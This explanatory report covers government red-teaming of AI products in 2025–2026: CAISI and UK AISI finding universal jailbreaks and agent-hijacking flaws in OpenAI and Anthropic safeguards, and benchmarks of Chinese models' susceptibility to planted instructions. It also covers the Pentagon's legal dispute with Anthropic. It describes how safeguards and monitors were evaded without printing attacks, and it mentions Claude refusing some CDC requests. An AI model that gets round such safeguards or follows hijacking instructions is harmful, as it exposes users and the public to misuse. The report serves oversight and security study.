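A CAISI team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents used early access to the product to learn how it worked, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further work it developed a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed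 it within one business day.

The flaws were in the product customers were already using. If an authority had tested ChatGPT Agent briefly before release, it could easily have missed both flaws and approved the product. OpenAI could repair them quickly because it runs the product on its own servers. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't patch the copies other people have downloaded.

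Other companies' agents are vulnerable too. An agent reads emails, websites and code written by strangers, who may have planted instructions there for it to follow. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 frontier models this way. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not consistently more secure. These differences matter more than the fact that every model failed at least once, since one success among so many attempts is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary user.

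### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but protected the product as if it could.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic monitors. The first picks out content about biology, and the second analyses that content to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons. The second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, according to *ChatGPT agent*, the system card in which OpenAI describes the product's risks and tests.

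OpenAI gave the British team prototypes of these safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and models with some guardrails removed. The testers could read the second monitor's written reasoning, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the team could probe others separately, and it suspended the bans that would have locked the testers out.

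UK AISI's team looked for universal jailbreaks by repeatedly attacking a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds, with meetings about once a week. The first rounds used an older model, o3, and an early version of the protections. Over four rounds, the team found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in the system card that it had patched all seven and would send the updated system back for further testing. The card doesn't show whether UK AISI had checked every patch before the launch.

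Over the whole period, UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the monitors and the product's configuration. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses by changing the software, and others by changing how it enforced its rules or by training its classifiers further. It also kept a set of the jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitors.

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's own refusals, one of which also got past every other layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the model's system card, *GPT-5*, and did not hold back the release.

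OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. While preparing ChatGPT Agent, the company had put two days of its red-teamers' activity through its normal enforcement process, and staff banned every red-teamer who was active on those days. This result gives some support to OpenAI's argument, but it doesn't show how well the process would work against someone who spread the attempts over many accounts, a tactic that OpenAI also tries to detect.

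### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because it trains them on written rules about what to allow and what to block. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They received prototypes before deployment and continued testing afterwards.

Anthropic acknowledged that the testers found universal jailbreaks and other ways to mislead its classifiers or disguise harmful requests. The company patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem that led it to restructure its whole safeguard architecture.

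Engineers can fix some jailbreaks quickly, but a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to repair. For a quick fix, a language model generates variations on a known jailbreak, and engineers train a new classifier on them. Anthropic said training took 30 to 40 minutes and checks took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. In one trial, this method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the new classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of legitimate advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

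Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than 10–20% of days. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past a previous version of its classifiers on one question about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight questions, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. This gave the prediction some support, but Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

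### Conditions for useful testing

Both developers attribute the results to repeated rounds, deep access and direct contact between technical teams. Repetition matters because testers have to attack a safeguard again to find out whether a repair works. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before a release. Direct contact speeds up each round. For example, when UK AISI found something, OpenAI could build a special configuration so the team could investigate further.

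The institutes agree about access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing the non-public tools and safeguard details that the work required.

The GPT-5 tests also suggest that seeing safeguards from inside helps testers break them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through its API. It did not find a jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. UK AISI, which could see the safeguards from inside, found one. It had also spent months practising on earlier versions, so access may explain only part of the difference.

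However, the conditions that help testers repair a system make it harder to judge how safe the system is. Real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI may ban them before they finish, so a long list of flaws could mean either that the safeguards were poor or that the testers had unusually good access. Repairs also make the list out of date. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that after OpenAI fixed the flaws its red-teamers found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find new ones.

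One way to measure the strength of safeguards is to time how long an expert needs to find the next universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems that unnamed companies released six months apart. Both eventually answered questions about biological misuse, but the first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. This is a large improvement, though the comparison covers only two systems. Seven hours of expert work would also be a small obstacle for a government weapons programme, though a much larger one for a novice.

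UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available ones. Safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. The institute found that their strength depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. It still considers strong safeguards worthwhile because they delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives governments time to prepare.

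### How independent is the evidence?

Almost everything the public knows about the individual tests comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products failed them. The companies decided which flaws to mention and how to describe them. The institutes had published their own reports on the 2024 tests. In 2025, UK AISI's statement and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no findings and referred readers to the companies' posts, although NIST's statement credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements.

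Even simple facts are hard to check as a result. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless to attackers, whereas OpenAI attributes that judgement to CAISI. The article is based on OpenAI's post, so its account is probably a misreading, but CAISI's statement isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

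UK AISI's opinion of OpenAI's safeguards also became public through OpenAI, which reported the institute's view that they had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute's director confirmed part of this account in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), writing that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. He did not say how many each company had fixed.

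There are reasons to believe the companies' accounts. They made embarrassing admissions, including a 50% success rate, seven universal attacks and a rebuilt architecture, and OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5 jailbreak before it had finished patching it. *Risky Business*, a paper from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT Agent system card and the outside red-teaming for their transparency. The greater risk is that the companies left out advice they had rejected, rather than that they invented something. The two September posts describe successful repairs in some detail but mention no recommendations that either company turned down, if there were any.

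OpenAI also supplied the biological questions for the early-access tests of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, and its policies defined what counted as misuse. UK AISI could show that the safeguards failed to enforce those policies, but this kind of test doesn't assess whether the policies prohibit the right things.

The institutes depend on the companies for access, which gives them a reason not to criticise the companies publicly. Nothing published shows that this changed a finding. Beaumont says developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous.

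In January 2026 the British government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gave no running commentary on this because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As with the nuclear classifier, security justifies withholding the details of an attack, but not the number of serious flaws or whether the developer fixed them before release. UK AISI might have commercial reasons not to name the company whose safeguards failed in 10 minutes, but customers would benefit from knowing.

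### The five questions

Some of the testing took place before release, including UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and both institutes' work on Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but only after the launch.

As in 2024, the institutes had no announced power to stop or delay a release. GPT-5 went on sale with a known jailbreak. In 2026, by contrast, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline after government testers had red-teamed it.

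A company that ignored the testers in 2025 faced no official penalty, but it had a strong commercial reason to listen, because a flaw that lets strangers impersonate its customers could drive those customers away. That incentive is weaker for biological safeguards, where most of the harm from a failure would fall on people who had never used the product.

The developers knew that testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI had written the rules on biological misuse. But neither institute announced how many hours a safeguard had to withstand an expert's attacks, or how serious a jailbreak had to be to count against a release. The companies could dispute a finding with the testers directly, but again no release had been refused, so there was no refusal to appeal.

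## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

CAISI and UK AISI could not punish a developer, but the US Defense Department could, as a customer. In early 2026 it used that power against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. The dispute was about contract terms and did not involve any test results.

### The contracts and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which she wrote for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California after Anthropic sued. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements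 with the same maximum value in mid-2025.

By then the department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser rules than the commercial one. Military users could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

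The Pentagon tested Claude as a customer. Before it approved a new version for use, its staff and outside cloud providers tried the model on prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon could therefore keep any model off its own networks, but it had no authority over what Anthropic sold to anyone else.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

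Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also made his case publicly in an essay and a newspaper interview.

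Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

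At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The following week, the dispute over military contracts spread to the NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks. The agency paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, though Lin did not specify which projects the orders covered.

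On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating. He sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does in law

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
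| What that party may do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | the same kinds of sabotage, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April 2026: no stay for Anthropic |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

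Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. Congress passed it in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Under the section 4713 designation, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

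A contractor that builds both fighter jets and airliners would therefore have to keep Claude out of the fighter programme but could use it for the airliners. Hegseth's announcement went much further by banning all dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported such a ban.

Customers were still alarmed. Law firms warned defence contractors to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA, which is unrelated to defence.

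### The case for each side

The government mainly argues that a supplier may not set military policy. In its view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, elected leaders answer for their decisions, and a company that adds its own limits takes some of that authority. As a practical example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either of the two limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product.

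The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic's software. AI models are opaque, so a supplier could introduce a harmful change in a new version without the buyer noticing. Officials noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped resolve the refusals, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

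Anthropic replied that it had taken a lawful position in a contract negotiation and that the government had punished it for defending that position in public. It accepted that the military makes military decisions. But it said it knew from training and testing Claude where the model was likely to fail, and had said so openly, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. It added that the department could buy from another supplier if it disliked the terms. The company argued that the principle affected every contractor whose views the government dislikes, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

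The government's argument is a good reason to change suppliers, because a general shouldn't have to wonder whether a vendor's terms of service permit an order. But it does little to justify barring an office furniture maker from selling to both Anthropic and the army, especially when Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. The question of trust is harder because the department's tests might miss a well-hidden change, though the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

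### Two courts, two answers

Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. The department could still choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

In August she decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour. She held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage by an adversary and doesn't cover a company that bargains openly. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record discussed milder measures. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but it backed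 away from this claim and did not dispute that the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing. For two years the department had accepted the two limits and praised the product. Officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute had reached the press, and they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, because using it would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

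The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

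On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, that this amounts to "manipulating" the product, and that section 4713 requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

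The two readings of the statutes can both stand because the statutes are worded differently, and Katsas said he had no quarrel with Lin's conclusion about the other law. The courts disagree much more about free speech. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The Washington majority found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Since Anthropic refused the terms and voiced criticism at the same time, the evidence can support either view, though Hegseth's post, which complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", makes Lin's the more natural one.

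Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, as its biological safeguards show. A secretary would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary, but the definition would give the company little protection. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic made this argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

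On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse the request. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work. Neither ruling bars other federal agencies from using Claude.

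### How the rest of the industry responded

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater". He was writing about a rival during a crisis, so his opinion is weak evidence about the safeguards. The agreement showed that the department had an alternative, which weakened Anthropic's bargaining position.

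Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in Washington in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 people who work on AI told the court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. Technology trade associations supported Anthropic in both courts. Their members had to work out what to do with products that already contained Claude's output, and they feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process.

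### The price of refusing

The dispute gives a rough idea of how much money a developer can lose by refusing the US government. Losing the 2025 agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so most of the threatened loss was business with other customers. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant, and Lin's injunction blocked many of the measures after four weeks. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring.

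The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April the company offered officials access to its new Mythos model for defending computer networks. News reports indicated that the NSA, part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, had begun to deploy it. A developer whose model is clearly better than the alternatives can refuse more of the government's demands than one that is easily replaced.

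The lesson for other developers depends on which court is right about the administration's motive. If Lin is right, a company might escape punishment by refusing quietly. If the Washington majority is right, refusing a contract term can be enough to bring punishment, even when the company explains itself politely and offers to leave. Either way, any developer the government asked to delay a model later in 2026 already knew how far the administration had gone in a dispute over two contract clauses.

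### The five questions

The Pentagon reviewed Claude before using it, but it did not review models before their public release and had no power to stop a release. Anthropic kept launching models while under the designation. In June, an export-control order issued under a different law forced one offline. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, it would have compelled Anthropic to supply a model rather than withhold one.

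However, defying the government had far more serious consequences for Anthropic than it did for any company under the testing arrangements of 2024 and 2025. A company with few government customers would have less to lose, though Hegseth also tried to use his ban to put pressure on such companies through every contractor they deal with.

Hegseth had put the "any lawful use" rule in writing, so Anthropic knew exactly what the department wanted, but it had much less warning of what would get it designated a supply-chain risk. The government's case eventually rested largely on a loss of trust, and a developer can't check in advance whether it will keep the government's trust.

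Anthropic appealed with some success, but could do so only after the government had acted. The company learned the reasons for the designation through its own lawsuit. The Washington court took more than six months to rule on the section 4713 designation, and the original 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed by then.

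## The US testing centre and its agreements with five developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, depends on the developers' cooperation. It has no contracts to withdraw, whereas the Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic as a customer. CAISI also depends on its superiors in the administration, who in 2026 removed a director within days of his appointment, halted the centre's public reports and began to bring its senior staff under the White House.

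### The mission since June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The testing continued after this change of tone, but CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick's examples do not include more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

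Lutnick also gave CAISI work that was more about competition than safety. It was to compare American models with those of adversaries, track how widely other countries' models were spreading, and search them for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone could trigger). It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That duty can conflict with measuring the risks of American models, because an alarming finding would help a foreign government justify the rules CAISI is supposed to resist.

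The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the centre became CAISSI. The mission statement on NIST's website is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### What the five developers agreed to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*).

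Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones cover joint research and testing before and after release. They also provide for sharing information and "voluntary product improvements", which means a developer can decide whether to fix what the testers find.

Test results depend partly on whether a developer reduces a model's safeguards for the testers or removes them altogether. A developer can switch off the filters around a model but leave in place its training to refuse dangerous requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the capabilities of three American models for comparison, using versions without the filters but with the trained refusals intact. A model that still refuses some tasks may score lower than it could, so these results could understate what someone could do after removing the refusals as well.

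Experts from other agencies regularly give feedback on the evaluations through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but some of the most important questions about weapons and cyberattacks involve secrets. Specialists from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies help fill this gap because, in classified settings, they can use knowledge that CAISI could not put into a public test.

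NIST's announcement omits most of the terms that would show how binding the agreements are. It does not state how long the testers get, which new models a developer must submit, whether the developer must wait for the results, or who in government may read them. NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has complied.

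Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list. It backed outside testing in principle at the Bletchley summit. It has also published the weights of its Llama models, and testing before release matters most for such models because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI doesn't need Meta's consent to test a model once its weights are public, but by then attackers can use the model too. NIST's announcement does not mention Meta, so it is unclear whether the company declined an agreement or CAISI had not yet reached one with it. Amazon, which signed the 2023 White House commitments alongside Meta, is not on the list either.

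### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI has published far more about its tests of Chinese models than about its work under the agreements. The Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so CAISI can download them and run them on its own servers without dealing with the developer. Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

The first large evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.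 With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

By April 2026 DeepSeek had a much stronger model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with American models about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports a lag of about eight months. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of them used non-public questions, whose answers the model was less likely to have seen in training.

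To turn scores on different tests into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of unequal difficulty. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time under this formula.

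This is a tidy summary, but the formula assumes that a model has one ability for everything. The individual scores show how much that hides. These are from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4% | not tested | 40.7% | 57.2% |
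| Hacking challenges | 39.3% | 32% (estimated) | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

The four models score almost the same in mathematics, partly because the test has become too easy to separate them. In hacking, GPT-5.5 solves nearly twice as many challenges as GLM-5.2. A single figure for the lag averages over such differences, so it is of little use to a government worried about cyberattacks. CAISI therefore calculated a separate cyber score for GLM-5.2. Overall, the model performed like an American one released six months earlier, but in cybersecurity it performed like one released four months earlier.

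The first row of the table comes from ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the tester gives the model the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it. The model has to use these to build the most powerful attack it can, and earns marks for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. Partial marks make the test more informative than the hacking challenges of 2024, which recorded only whether a model succeeded.

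CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating such a purpose. A criminal could therefore get help by leaving out the motive. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

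For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters on and the Chinese models without any. That is a fair comparison for someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own computer, where nobody else's filters would apply. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 as Z.ai provides it to customers, so the comparison may be unfair to that version. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its trained refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

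### DualChem

CAISI builds some of its tests with outside help. The chemistry benchmark DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, came out of a research agreement the two announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security field to start with. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

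Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, was more surprised by which questions the models answered than by their scores. She had expected models to refuse more often as a question's risk rose and its benefit fell, but Scale found no such relationship. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a potential harmful use for it.

This finding may be less alarming than it sounds, because DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous and a chemist with a legitimate purpose would want them answered. It still shows that a model can recognise a risk without acting on it, so a developer can't rely on that recognition as a safeguard.

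Scale said it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. It has a commercial reason to offer this because it sells testing services, but a small centre may find the offer hard to turn down.

### A small budget and a vacant post

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. The ratio is uncertain, since Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. By either estimate, Britain spends several times as much to test models that are mostly American. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget.

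CAISI and UK AISI differ in more than funding. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence that CAISI achieves less, because the companies write these documents and CAISI may report some findings only in classified form. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions.

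The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days later. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. His successor, Chris Fall, had no known ties to AI companies. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to CNews' *Директор по ИИ в администрации Трампа подал в отставку, проработав три месяца* (2026). Fall announced the May agreements and resigned in July, after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while keeping his own job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

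If Burns lost the post because of where he had worked, the government has made CAISI harder to staff. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at one of the companies that build the models.

### The halt in publication

In early June 2026, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported the halt in publication, citing people familiar with the matter. Some officials believed Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and they complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

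White House officials had also told CAISI in May to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the text from its website without explanation. There are no reports that the agreements ended. But a voluntary scheme is more credible when the public knows who has joined, and for a time the government was hiding the participation of these three companies.

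The halt was not complete. NIST published the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and six days later it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have made an exception for these studies because both covered Chinese models, on which the AI Action Plan requires CAISI to publish. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November, according to the Associated Press, the centre was no longer publishing its research. In late November its web page still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 as news.

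Security can justify removing details that would help attackers, or delaying a report until defenders have repaired their systems. But CAISI had already published scores in its evaluations of Chinese models without publishing working attacks. Its July report even included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the most capable American models in that field.

### Closer to the White House

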